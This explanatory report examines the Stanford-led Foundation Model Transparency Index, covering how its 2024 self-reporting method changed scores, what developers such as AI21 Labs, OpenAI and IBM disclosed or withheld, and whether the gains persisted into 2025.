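# The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1 (May 2024): what developers' own reports showed, and whether the gains lasted

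## What is the index, and why did its second edition ask developers to report on themselves?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main model. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads the project, with collaborators at other universities. A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The index has had three editions, released in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition to 58 in the second. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that it then fell to about 41.

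The researchers searched for public information themselves for the 2023 edition, but for the 2024 edition they asked each company to write a report on its own disclosures. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) released the results as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, later retitled *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Scores jumped in the same edition that the method changed, so interpreting the jump requires knowing the method in some detail.

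### The hundred indicators

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) splits transparency into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Thirty-two concern what goes into a model (the upstream domain): data, the work of people who write or label data, and computing power. Thirty-three concern the model itself, including its size, its capabilities, its risks and how the developer tested them. The remaining 35 (the downstream domain) cover what happens after release, from usage policies to the number of people affected. The three domains are divided into 23 subdomains. Each indicator is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many questions the team wrote about it, such as seven on compute and two on access to the training data.

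Each indicator has a written threshold. To earn the point for compute usage, a developer must state how much computation building the model took, normally in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), to at least one significant figure. The developer must also make clear whether the number covers one training run or includes additional runs and auxiliary models. To earn the point for data sources, the developer must name the websites, databases or suppliers, and saying only that the data came from the internet is not enough.

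Developers earn points only for disclosure. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while a company that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it does not. A company generally also earns the point if it states plainly that it does not do something, such as provide a feedback channel. When a disclosure seemed worth half a point, the scorers usually rounded up.

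Most companies release many models and document some better than others, so the team scores each company on a single flagship model. In 2023 the team itself chose the model it judged most salient or most capable.

### The 2023 edition

The first ten companies were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. For each model and indicator, the researchers used Google to search the developer's website for preset keywords and read the first ten results. They searched in a private browser window so that their search history would not affect the results. They also compiled a list of core documents for each model. They stopped looking once one piece of evidence settled an indicator, and they counted only information that was public on September 15, 2023.

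Two researchers then independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores and discussed the rest. The companies had two weeks to object. All ten replied, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each, gaining an average of 1.25 points.

The final scores averaged 37 out of 100, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. At least one company earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators, so most of what the team was asking for was something a competitor already published. Scores were by far the weakest in the upstream domain, where companies averaged 7.2 points out of 32 and AI21 Labs, Amazon and Inflection got none. No company had stated its compute usage precisely enough to earn the point, which surprised the researchers.

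### Objections to the first edition

Amazon disputed the choice of Titan Text as its flagship model. Titan Text was still in private preview, and a spokesman told Axios that it was premature to judge a model's transparency before it was generally available (*AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows*, 2023).

The more serious dispute was over Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. The team had scored it on BLOOMZ, which came out of BigScience, a year-long open research collaboration that Hugging Face led. BLOOMZ is a further-trained version of BLOOM, the collaboration's better-known model, and it scored 53. On October 26, 2023 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), written with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. A corrected version stands on the blog of EleutherAI,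 a research group that builds open models. The four disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. (Two of the index's own authors had contributed to BLOOM.)

The critics' main objection is that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, which differs from transparency as researchers understand it. Researchers call a model transparent when they can get its trained parameters (the weights), its data and its evaluation procedure, and can check the developer's statements against them. By the critics' count, releasing weights and data earns 3 points out of 100. The index team had answered that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators, but the critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though OpenAI has not released its weights.

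Many other questions make sense only for a company that runs a hosted service. The critics counted more than ten that do not apply to BLOOMZ, or to any research model under a permissive license. For example, Hugging Face could find out what fraction of applications built on BLOOMZ belongs to each market sector only by spying on people who downloaded the model. The critics also objected to the checklist itself, arguing that a large company can hire staff to write something under every heading and raise its score without changing anything it does, while a small research group cannot.

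The critics have a point about the weighting, and Bommasani and colleagues would probably not dispute the facts behind it. They deliberately included the downstream domain, reasoning that AI affects society most directly through its use, and they chose to assess companies because companies last long enough to track. The critics want transparency so that they can reproduce and verify a model, while Bommasani and colleagues want it in order to hold companies accountable. The three developers with open weights all finished in the top four, despite the bias the critics describe.

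Only some of the critics' factual charges hold up. They rescored BLOOMZ at 87%, then at 85% in the corrected version. They withdrew a complaint that the index gave no credit for releasing weights, because one indicator does. In the first version, they also complained that BLOOMZ lost points for not publishing the pay and location of its data workers, but BLOOMZ had earned six of the seven points on data labor, so at most one of those two could have been missing. They were also wrong to suggest that the index team had ruled out open-access papers as evidence, since the team's list of core documents includes the papers on both BLOOM and BLOOMZ.

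Other charges look stronger. The critics report that the BLOOMZ paper names the owner of the computers used for training, yet BLOOMZ got no point for disclosing this. If so, somebody overlooked it, a mistake that searching by keyword makes likely. The disagreement over data is subtler. Bommasani and colleagues praised the documentation of the dataset behind BLOOM but held that it did not cover the extra data used for BLOOMZ; the critics replied that the BLOOMZ model card links to those details as well. The team could have avoided part of this dispute by scoring BLOOM, which the critics considered the real flagship and which other researchers had documented in detail, including its carbon emissions.

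### Why the team changed the method

In their 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues list four drawbacks of searching for public information. The information is scattered, so the researchers may have missed some. What they found was often only indirectly relevant to an indicator, so scorers had to rely more on their own judgment. Searching also takes a lot of work. Finally, scoring companies only on what is already public doesn't prompt them to disclose more.

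The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1 openly states the assumption behind self-reporting, which is that a company knows its own model best and has every reason to argue its own case, so the evidence it compiles should be complete. In a footnote, it also questions whether a fact is public in any sense that matters if a systematic and laborious search cannot find it. The 2023 method had, in a way, tested whether an outsider could find the information, which the 2024 method no longer does.

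Stanford CRFM's *Plans for v1.1 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which the team posted in February 2024, gives one more reason for asking developers to report on themselves. Letting them name their own flagship model would reduce disagreement over the team's choice. The team also hoped that the exercise would grow into standard transparency reporting, which the White House and the G7 had both recommended.

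### The 2024 procedure, step by step

Between December 2023 and January 2024, the team wrote to the leadership of 19 companies. Ten were from the 2023 edition, and the nine new ones included IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. Fourteen companies agreed to take part. Cohere and Inflection, both in the 2023 edition, declined.

In February each of the 14 developers named its flagship model and submitted a report with an entry for every indicator. The team advised them to weigh resources spent, capabilities and societal impact when choosing the model. AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI kept the models they were scored on in 2023. The other five returning developers chose different ones. Amazon chose Titan Text Express. Hugging Face submitted jointly with the software company ServiceNow and BigCode, another open collaboration, for the code-writing model StarCoder. Like the first edition, the second therefore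 did not score BLOOM.

In March two researchers independently scored all 1,400 pairs. A company had to state a fact explicitly to get the point, even a fact it thought too obvious to mention, such as who owned its hardware. The scorers agreed on 85.3% of pairs and settled the other 206 by discussion. That is practically the 2023 figure. The team had expected direct answers to make scoring less subjective, and on this measure there is little sign that they did. (A correction for chance would favor 2024 slightly, because two scorers agree by luck less often when the points split closer to half and half.)

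Companies rebutted their scores in April, and this step differed most from the 2023 procedure. In 2023 a company could only point to documents that had been public by the cutoff date, whereas in 2024 it could turn a zero into a point by disclosing the missing fact. The exchanges ran for weeks, by email and video call. Each company then validated its final report and approved its release, and the team published the scores and reports together in May, a month later than planned. The reports also mark where a company disclosed useful information that didn't earn a point.

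| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10, the team's selection | 19 contacted, 14 took part |
| Choice of flagship | Index team | Company |
| Evidence | Team's search of public documents | Company's report, new facts allowed |
| Agreement between scorers | 85.2% of 1,000 pairs | 85.3% of 1,400 pairs |
| Rebuttal | Two weeks | Several weeks, with calls |
| Company validates its report | No | Yes |
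| Indicators and thresholds | Original 100 | Unchanged |

The last row matters most for comparing the two editions because the team kept all 100 indicators and the standard for each, so a given disclosure should earn the same point in both. The team did not rewrite the indicators until 2025.

### Which objections survived

The new procedure addresses the complaint about overlooked documents fairly well, because a company can now cite, for example, the page where its paper names the hardware owner. It also ends the dispute over which model is a company's flagship, but the team cannot check whether a company has picked its most important model or just its best-documented one.

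Asking developers to report on themselves partly answers the complaint about inapplicable questions. The critics had thought it unreasonable to take points from researchers for failing to disclaim, in advance, every practice that someone might later ask about. A report with an entry for each indicator lets a developer that stores no user data say so and earn the point. But several companies asked the team to mark some indicators "not applicable", and the team couldn't, because it scored every indicator as either one or zero.

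The indicators stayed the same, so every objection to them still applied. Weights and data were still worth 3 points. The worry about staffing may have grown, because companies, rather than the researchers, now had to gather the evidence. Stanford CRFM reported that by February 2024, three of the 18 companies it had approached had declined for lack of capacity. But startups such as Adept, Aleph Alpha and Writer did take part, so the burden was evidently not prohibitive for a small firm that wanted to.

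When introducing the critique, Lambert also pointed out that outsiders cannot verify most of what a developer says about a closed model. This applies to the documents the team found in 2023, and at least as much to a report that a developer writes to be scored.

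## What did the developers' reports reveal, and what stayed hidden?

The 14 developers averaged 57.93 points out of 100, and the median was 57. The team behind StarCoder came first with 85, ahead of AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha with 75 each. Adept, a startup that builds AI agents, came last with 33, only four points below the average of the 2023 edition. Stanford CRFM (2024) published the reports for these models:

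| Developer | Flagship model | Open weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, Hugging Face, ServiceNow | StarCoder | Yes | 85 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | 75 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | No | 75 |
| IBM | Granite | No | 64 |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | Yes | 62 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | 60 |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | Yes | 58 |
| Writer | Palmyra X | No | 56 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes | 55 |
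| Anthropic | Claude 3 | No | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | 49 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra API | No | 47 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | No | 41 |
| Adept | Fuyu-8B | Yes | 33 |

Developers of open-weight models had lost most of their lead. The six in the table average about 59 points and the other eight about 57, compared with 51 and 31 in 2023. The medians are further apart, at 59 and 53.5, because Adept pulls down the open group's average. The line-up had changed, but closed developers such as AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha had also found that they could score well without releasing weights. This fits the EleutherAI critics' complaint that the index gives little credit for releasing weights.

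Developers still disclosed least about how they build their models, earning 46% of the upstream points, compared with 61% of the model points and 65% of the downstream points. Scores varied far more between subdomains than between domains. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports a gap of 86 percentage points between the most and least transparent subdomains.

Of the 100 indicators, 96 were met by at least one developer and 89 by more than one. Bommasani and colleagues took this as proof that much more disclosure is feasible, since a company that matched the best developer on each indicator would score 96.

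The argument is good, but it assumes that a disclosure burdens every developer about equally. BigCode trained StarCoder mainly on code whose licenses permit reuse, so it could open its data at little legal risk. A company that trained a chatbot on books and news articles would take a much larger risk by doing the same. The 89 indicators that several developers met therefore support the argument better than the seven that only one developer met.

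### What a disclosure looks like

Writer, a startup that sells AI writing tools to businesses, gave one of the fullest accounts of a training run. It trained Palmyra X on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 8.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. It reported emissions of 207 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

Outsiders can't inspect Writer's computers, but they can check whether its figures are consistent. The chips ran for about 1.8 million chip-hours, so the total computation works out to roughly 125 trillion operations per second per chip. That is 40% of an A100's theoretical maximum, a normal rate for a large training run. The electricity use comes to about 450 watts per chip, slightly above the chip's rated 400 watts, which makes sense if the total includes other equipment. The figures are therefore plausible, but they may not be independent measurements,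 because a company can estimate its electricity use from the number of chips and days.

OpenAI gave no information on the same question about compute. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) explains the zero by quoting the March 2023 GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "safety implications" as reasons to withhold details. It uses the same quotation to explain at least 11 of OpenAI's zeros on data, computing power and environmental impact.

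Much of OpenAI's report consists of evidence from 2023, with links to copies of web pages archived that September. The company added one new item, on whether it could detect text written by GPT-4. It said it had released a detection tool but had taken it down because it was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect such text. Such an admission earns the point. The Decoder, in *AI companies make progress on AI transparency*, reported that OpenAI's total rose from 48 to 49.

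AI21 Labs disclosed much more, publishing its first model card (a standard summary of a model's design, uses and limits) for Jurassic-2 and answering many questions for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It listed the sources as filtered web pages from Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the BookCorpus collection of books, the research archive arXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Training took eight weeks and 6.00 × 10^23 operations on 768 A100 and 2,048 Google TPUv4 chips.

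These numbers are less consistent with each other than Writer's. Running at full speed for eight weeks, that many chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^24 operations, so AI21 Labs would have used only 15% of their capacity. There may be an innocent explanation, such as some chips being used only part of the time. The company received the point even though it did not state whether its figure covers one training run or several, which the indicator explicitly calls for.

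The scorers were also lenient about energy. They called AI21 Labs' range of 570 to 760 megawatt-hours reasonably precise, although the indicator requires one significant figure and the first digit could be 5, 6 or 7.

A bigger problem is that some of AI21 Labs' answers contradict each other. The company earned points for stating that no third parties took part in developing Jurassic-2 and that it does no data augmentation. It also earned a point for describing where people work on its data, in an answer that said outside organizations helped with filtering and augmentation, and another for reproducing the instructions it gives to an outside data vendor. These answers can't all be right as written, although the company may have understood "third parties" more narrowly than the indicator defines it. The scorers evidently judged each answer against its own threshold without comparing it with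 the others. AI21 Labs' score of 75 is therefore a fair count of the questions it answered adequately, but its answers don't make clear who worked on Jurassic-2.

Aleph Alpha, which had the same score, disclosed information about its data workers, which most developers said little about. But outsiders could not necessarily examine a model that scored highly. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, wrote that the project had considered adding Aleph Alpha's Luminous but could not find the model. He had found plenty of documentation on the company's website and presumed that the Stanford team had relied on it.

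Dingemanse also wondered whether Luminous had ever been a functioning language model. That is speculation, and by the time he wrote, Aleph Alpha had announced that it was moving away from building its own models and had marked Luminous as deprecated. His difficulty in finding the model still illustrates Lambert's objection that outsiders can't check such claims.

### What stayed closed

Access to training data got worse. Two of the index's indicators measure whether outsiders can query the data and whether they can obtain it directly. Developers earned four of the 20 possible points on these indicators (20%) in 2023 and two of 28 (7%) in 2024. Because the number of points fell as well as the percentage, the newcomers' low scores explain only part of the decline.

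Developers also told the public very little about the legal status of their data. Stanford CRFM found no real progress on disclosing copyright, licenses or personal information. AI21 Labs made new disclosures but gave no information on any of these three. It did name its data sources, which lets others investigate some of these questions themselves. For example, anyone who knows that a company used BookCorpus can look into the rights to those books.

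The impact subdomain, which covers what happens once people use a model, scored 15%. It contains all four of the indicators that nobody met:

- the share of applications in each market sector
- the number of people affected
- usage statistics that describe the model's effects on users
- usage by country

AI21 Labs tried to answer these four indicators, and the one on the number of applications, with the same paragraph. It wrote that customers had built thousands of applications on its models, that millions of people used them every day, and that the customers came from more than 30 countries and from industries including retail, healthcare and education. It scored zero on all five indicators.

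The scoring of market sectors looks strict compared with the leniency on energy. Under the written threshold, a summary can be "potentially vague or incomplete", and AI21 Labs had listed eight industries. But the indicator is about the fraction of applications in each sector, and the list gave no proportions. It shows that healthcare is one of Jurassic-2's markets, but not whether hospitals depend heavily on the model.

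Within most topics, developers disclosed what was easy first. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks, but only five published evaluations of unintentional harm, such as biased answers to ordinary questions, and four of intentional harm, such as help with writing malware. A company can describe risks in a few general paragraphs that would fit any language model, but to evaluate them it has to test its own model and publish results that may embarrass it. Safeguards follow the same pattern, since Stanford CRFM lists evidence of their effectiveness among the areas without real progress.

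A description and an evaluation are worth one point each, so a developer can add many points to its total before disclosing the facts that a regulator or a worried customer would most want.

### Why developers withheld information

Bommasani and colleagues also recorded the reasons developers gave for leaving questions unanswered. The reasons are quite different, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

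Some developers feared that disclosing their training data would expose them to lawsuits. A company that lists the books it trained on may give evidence to authors who want to sue it, while a competitor that discloses nothing is safer. Appeals to good practice are unlikely to change that calculation. A law requiring every developer to publish its sources would remove the disadvantage of going first, but not the risk of a lawsuit. To address that risk, lawmakers would have to settle when developers may train on copyrighted work, or let them report their sources to a regulator in confidence.

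Trade secrets are easier to deal with, in principle. If all developers had to publish their compute, each would give up its own secret but learn its competitors'. Letting developers publish later could also help, because details of an old model are worth less to a competitor. But OpenAI still had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute when the 2024 edition appeared, 14 months after the model's release, so companies may not publish old secrets without outside pressure.

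In other cases the developer did not have the information. Meta, for example, did not know how people were using downloaded copies of Llama 2. Requiring disclosure does not help in these cases until somebody collects the data. For some facts, such as energy use, that means requiring developers to measure and keep records, but data on how people use open-weight models would probably have to come from surveys by outside researchers.

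Developers sometimes lack information that other companies hold. A cloud provider knows how much water its data centers use, and a business customer knows how many people use the product it has built on a model. For environmental effects other than carbon, AI21 Labs referred readers to Google's and Amazon's sustainability pages. It got no point because those pages do not cover the training of Jurassic-2. The sensible remedy is either to make the company that holds the information disclose it or to have developers require disclosure in their contracts with suppliers and customers.

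Contracts can also prevent disclosure. AI21 Labs said it had looked into the protections for its data workers but that its contracts did not allow it to publish the details. It offered to share them with customers who signed a confidentiality agreement, but this earned no point because the index counts only public information. OpenAI, which disclosed far less overall, earned the point because it had stated in a footnote to the GPT-4 technical report that annotators may refuse tasks they find unpleasant, among other protections. So at least some of this information can be published, and a developer could insist on the right to publish it when it next hires a vendor.

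Finally, developers cited the work involved in internal approval. Even when nobody objects to releasing a fact, engineers have to find it, and lawyers and managers have to approve the wording. Voluntary reporting addresses this obstacle best. Stanford CRFM recommends that developers publish a transparency report for every major model, and a company that does so regularly can reuse its template and approval process.

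### Advice to buyers and policymakers

Some companies took part because their customers had been asking for this kind of information. AI21 gave this reason when it announced its score, writing that companies had been asking all language model providers for more transparency. Bommasani and colleagues advise buyers to use this leverage by asking for disclosure when they choose a model.

Buyers probably have more influence over a firm like AI21 Labs, which sells mainly to businesses, than over one with hundreds of millions of individual users. But buyers ask for the information they need themselves. A bank may want to know where a model's data came from, but it has less reason to ask what the data workers earn or how many people use the model in Kenya. AI21 Labs said its customers had prompted it to share more, but it left blank the wages, employer and location of its data workers.

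Stanford CRFM advises policymakers to focus on areas where voluntary disclosure has failed. It distinguishes sustained opacity, where nothing improved between the 2023 and 2024 editions, from systemic opacity, where all companies disclose little or nothing. Impact is the clearest candidate for a legal requirement, because no developer has set an example for the others on four of its indicators.

The team also wants governments to write more exact rules. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues had already argued in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) that official transparency requirements often lack precision. Governments could take wording from the indicators, such as the exact threshold for compute. Regulators would then have to enforce every part of that wording, which the index's scorers did not do with AI21 Labs.

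## Why did the average score rise by 21 points?

About two-thirds of the rise came from facts that companies had never published before. Stanford CRFM reported that the 14 developers gave new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In their 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues put the effect at 14.2 points per developer, since some of the new information fell short of the thresholds. Subtracting 14.2 from the 2024 average of 57.9 leaves 43.7, still about 7 points above the 2023 average. (The 43.7, like the other sums and averages below, is a calculation from the published scores and not an official figure.)

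Several things could account for those 7 points:

- Five of the eight returning developers chose a new flagship model, which may have had better documentation.
- Two companies left the index and six joined.
- Companies pointed the team to public facts that the 2023 search had missed.
- Companies published documents in the months between the two editions.
- The scorers may have become more lenient.

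The change in which companies were scored explains only about 2 of the 21 points. The eight returning companies gained 19 points on average, rising from about 39 to 58. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, so they barely changed the 2024 average. The extra 2 points came from the departure of Cohere and Inflection, which had averaged only about 28 in 2023.

Those 2 points may not belong to the unexplained 7, since some newcomers also owed much of their score to new information. Sorting this out would take a count for each developer, which anyone can do because Stanford CRFM has put the indicator scores and the reports in a public repository.

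The eight companies gained an average of 19 points, but the gains were uneven. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Hugging Face 32 and Amazon 29, almost three-quarters of the total. The other five gained an average of about 8. Hugging Face and Amazon had both changed models, and Amazon's 2023 score was for a model in private preview. Some of Amazon's gain may therefore reflect documentation that a company would normally publish at launch.

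### The developers that kept the same model

Three developers kept the same flagship model, so a new model cannot explain their gains:

| Developer | Model | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |

Stanford CRFM labeled each answer in AI21 Labs' report as new or not. By a count of those labels, 47 of the company's 75 points came from new answers and 28 from facts already public. AI21 Labs had scored 25 in 2023, so nearly all of its gain was new disclosure. The 47 points include all 21 of its upstream points. Wan and colleagues later put new information at roughly half of AI21 Labs' points, somewhat below the 63% found by this count. The company earned almost a quarter of all the points that the 14 developers received for new information.

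The difference between 28 and 25 is a rough estimate of how much researchers missed or judged differently in the 2023 search. For example, AI21 Labs got one of the three points on access to its model in 2023 and two in 2024, although neither answer was new. One answer describes how customers sign up for an account and cites the company's public website.

Even this small difference is uncertain. Stanford CRFM labeled two of the 28 answers as not new, even though it cited the 2024 report itself as their source. If those two were new, the difference shrinks to one point. However, AI21 Labs had published little by 2023, so there was less for a search to miss than at a company with long technical papers.

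OpenAI's result helps check whether the scorers became more lenient, because the company relied mostly on the same documents both times. The scorers gave GPT-4 four of 24 points on data, data labor and compute in 2023, and four again in 2024, when OpenAI itself had disclosed nothing new in those entries. If they had generally loosened their standards, that number should have risen. But OpenAI's result can't rule out that they were more generous toward answers companies wrote for them than toward old documents.

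The effect of switching to a new model is also hard to measure. The three developers that kept their model gained 19 points on average, the same as the five that switched. But without AI21 Labs, the other two gained an average of 3.5 points. Switching may have helped a great deal or not at all, depending on whether AI21 Labs is typical of developers that kept their model.

### Where points overstate openness

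The thresholds were the same in both editions, so generous rules alone don't explain the rise. But a company answering 100 questions can earn points under those rules that a researcher searching its website would miss. For example, the company can report that it doesn't do something, which companies seldom state on their websites.

The clearest case is data labor, where developers earned 17% of the points in 2023 and 50% in 2024. Three of the 14 developers said they used no outside labor, and without them the 2024 figure drops to 36%. For it to drop that far, each of the three must have earned nearly all seven labor points.

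Under the index's rules, a developer with no data workers to protect gets the point for labor protections, for instance. Saying that it has none is informative, but this one fact earned about seven points. That accounts for only about 1 point of the 21-point rise in the overall average. It matters much more for the data labor score, which tripled across all developers but only roughly doubled among those that didn't make this statement.

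AI21 Labs also earned several points with the same text. One passage explained that the company monitors its systems, can warn users or suspend their accounts, and lets them dispute its decisions. That passage, once with an extra sentence, earned six points:

- enforcement of the usage policy
- justification of enforcement actions
- appeals
- enforcement of the model behavior policy
- monitoring of use
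- redress for harm

AI21 Labs earned three more points, for data curation, privacy and copyright, with one sentence saying that it had excluded websites whose "robot files" indicated copyrighted material or personal information. The scorers did not question this odd claim. A robots file normally lists pages that automated crawlers should avoid, and does not indicate whether a page contains personal information.

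Another six of the company's new points came from answers amounting to "none". AI21 Labs said it had:

- no data augmentation
- no filtering of harmful data
- no third-party partners
- no additional dependencies
- no defined protocol for giving outsiders usage data
- no government inquiries

Some of these answers are valuable. A buyer would probably want to know that nobody had filtered harmful content out of the training data. The point for usage data is more misleading, because a developer earns it either by explaining how outsiders can get the data or by saying that it doesn't share them, and the score alone doesn't show which. But not every such admission earns a point. AI21 Labs got none for saying that it had reported no pre-release evaluations of the model's capabilities.

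The scorers sometimes had to guess what a disclosure meant. AI21 Labs gave its carbon emissions as "2-300 tCO2eq", which literally means 2 to 300 tonnes. The scorers took it to mean 200 to 300 tonnes and awarded the point. They were probably right, since the electricity the company reported would produce about that much on an ordinary power grid. But the point was supposed to require a figure precise enough to need no interpretation.

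No threshold can fix the other two weaknesses of self-reporting. Companies choose which model counts as their flagship, and outsiders cannot check most claims about a closed model.

Scores are also biased downward, because a developer gets zero for a fact it leaves implicit or only partly discloses. For example, OpenAI had described its use of human labor but got no point because it had not made clear which stages of data preparation involved people.

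AI21 Labs disclosed new information on 12 indicators without earning a point on any of them. Asked who created its training data, it replied that most internet users are from industrialized countries, wealthy, younger and male. The scorers reasonably found this too general. In other cases the company disclosed something substantive, such as the rough number of applications built on its models. Developers averaged about 2.4 such indicators each, and AI21 Labs accounts for more than a third of the total.

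### Did the index cause the improvement?

In their 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement. This is almost certainly true in the narrow sense that companies disclosed information because they were asked for it. For most of AI21 Labs' new answers, the only source Stanford CRFM lists is the report the company wrote in response to the index's 100 questions. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes for preparing these reports.

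It is harder to show that the index made companies more open than they would otherwise have become. Bommasani and colleagues cite two precedents. One is Kogen's research on the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. The parallel is close because that index also judges companies largely by what they publish.

The other is Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up to an audit of commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The first audit had publicly named three companies whose systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini tested the three systems again, all had improved, and they did better than those of two companies the first audit had not covered.

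This is stronger evidence than the transparency index provides. Raji and Buolamwini measured the errors themselves, while the 2024 edition relied on companies' own reports. They also had two companies for comparison, but no earlier results for them, so they could not tell whether those companies had improved too. Stanford's team scored only companies that had agreed to take part, and has no comparable scores for companies that did not take part. The precedents make it plausible that a public ranking changes what companies do, but they don't show how many of the 21 points the ranking explains.

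Developers also faced other pressures in the same months. AI21 Labs was responding to requests from its customers, but it also used its result for publicity. In *AI21 receives a top score on Stanford University transparency index*, the company promoted its newer model, Jamba-Instruct, and said it looked forward to submitting it to the next round. This wish for good publicity counts partly in favor of the index, since without a ranking there would have been no top score to advertise.

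The effect of regulation is also hard to separate from the effect of the index. The European Union was completing its AI Act in the same period, but according to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition of the index had influenced the Act's transparency requirements. Some of the pressure from regulators may therefore have come indirectly from the index.

None of these pressures explains why OpenAI gained one point and AI21 Labs gained 50, since both faced the same questions and the same public ranking. The companies' willingness to take part seriously must have mattered a great deal. Wan and colleagues similarly concluded that scores in the 2025 edition depended considerably on how much effort companies put in.

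To isolate the effect of the index, researchers would need to know what companies disclose when nobody scores them. They could invite a random subset of companies and search for the same facts about the rest. But with only about 20 large developers, the result would depend heavily on which group included a company like AI21 Labs.

Randomizing the questions would probably work better. The team could write 200 indicators, send each company a random half, and later search public documents for answers to all 200. Customers, regulators and journalists would care about both halves about equally, so any extra disclosure on the half the company received would measure the effect of asking. To separate out the effect of publicity, the team could tell companies in advance that it would publish their scores on only some of those questions. However, a company that sets up a process for answering the questions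 it receives may start publishing answers to the others too, and the comparison would then understate the index's effect.

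## Did the gains last?

Most companies' gains did not last, although the fall in the average overstates the decline. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 40.69 points, 17 fewer than in 2024 and about 4 more than in 2023. About 11 of those 17 points came from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost about 6 points on average, and the team had rewritten most of the indicators between those editions.

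| Company | 2025 flagship model | Wrote own 2025 report | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Yes | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Yes | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Yes | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | 48 | 49 | 35 |
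| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | No | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | – | – | 14 |

(Wan and colleagues give conflicting 2025 scores for Meta and Anthropic in a few places, and the ones in the table fit the published average. The group averages below are again calculations from the published scores, not official figures.)

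IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. It earned all 34 upstream points, while the average company earned about 9. For example, IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement from the institute that houses the project, reports that IBM was also the only company that gave outsiders access to its training data and described the data well enough for researchers to recreate them. xAI and Midjourney, the lowest scorers, disclosed nothing about their training data.

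IBM's larger rivals could not necessarily do the same at the same cost. A $10 million model is small by the standards of Google or OpenAI, and Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute. Competitors would learn more from the details of those models. IBM also followed the format of the team's sample answers in almost every entry, so its score partly reflects how carefully it read the instructions. (CRFM has partnerships with both IBM and Google, which the team disclosed and said had not affected the scores.)

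### Fewer companies wrote their own reports

The team contacted 23 companies in 2025, and only 7 agreed to write reports, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this is a drop from 74% to 30%. All seven had also taken part in 2024. Seven others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that focuses on business customers. That reason is odd, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

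The team also picked six important companies that had not written reports and searched for their public information itself, much as it had in 2023. These six averaged 25.0 points, compared with 54.1 for the seven that wrote reports. If the team had scored only the companies that wrote reports, as in 2024, the published average would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 17. But that smaller fall would also have been misleading, because companies that refuse to take part are probably less open than the rest.

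Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the two groups. One is that a company writing its own report can publish facts that no search would have found, such as an organization chart of the people who built the model. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. (IBM alone may account for much of the upstream figure, since it earned every point there.)

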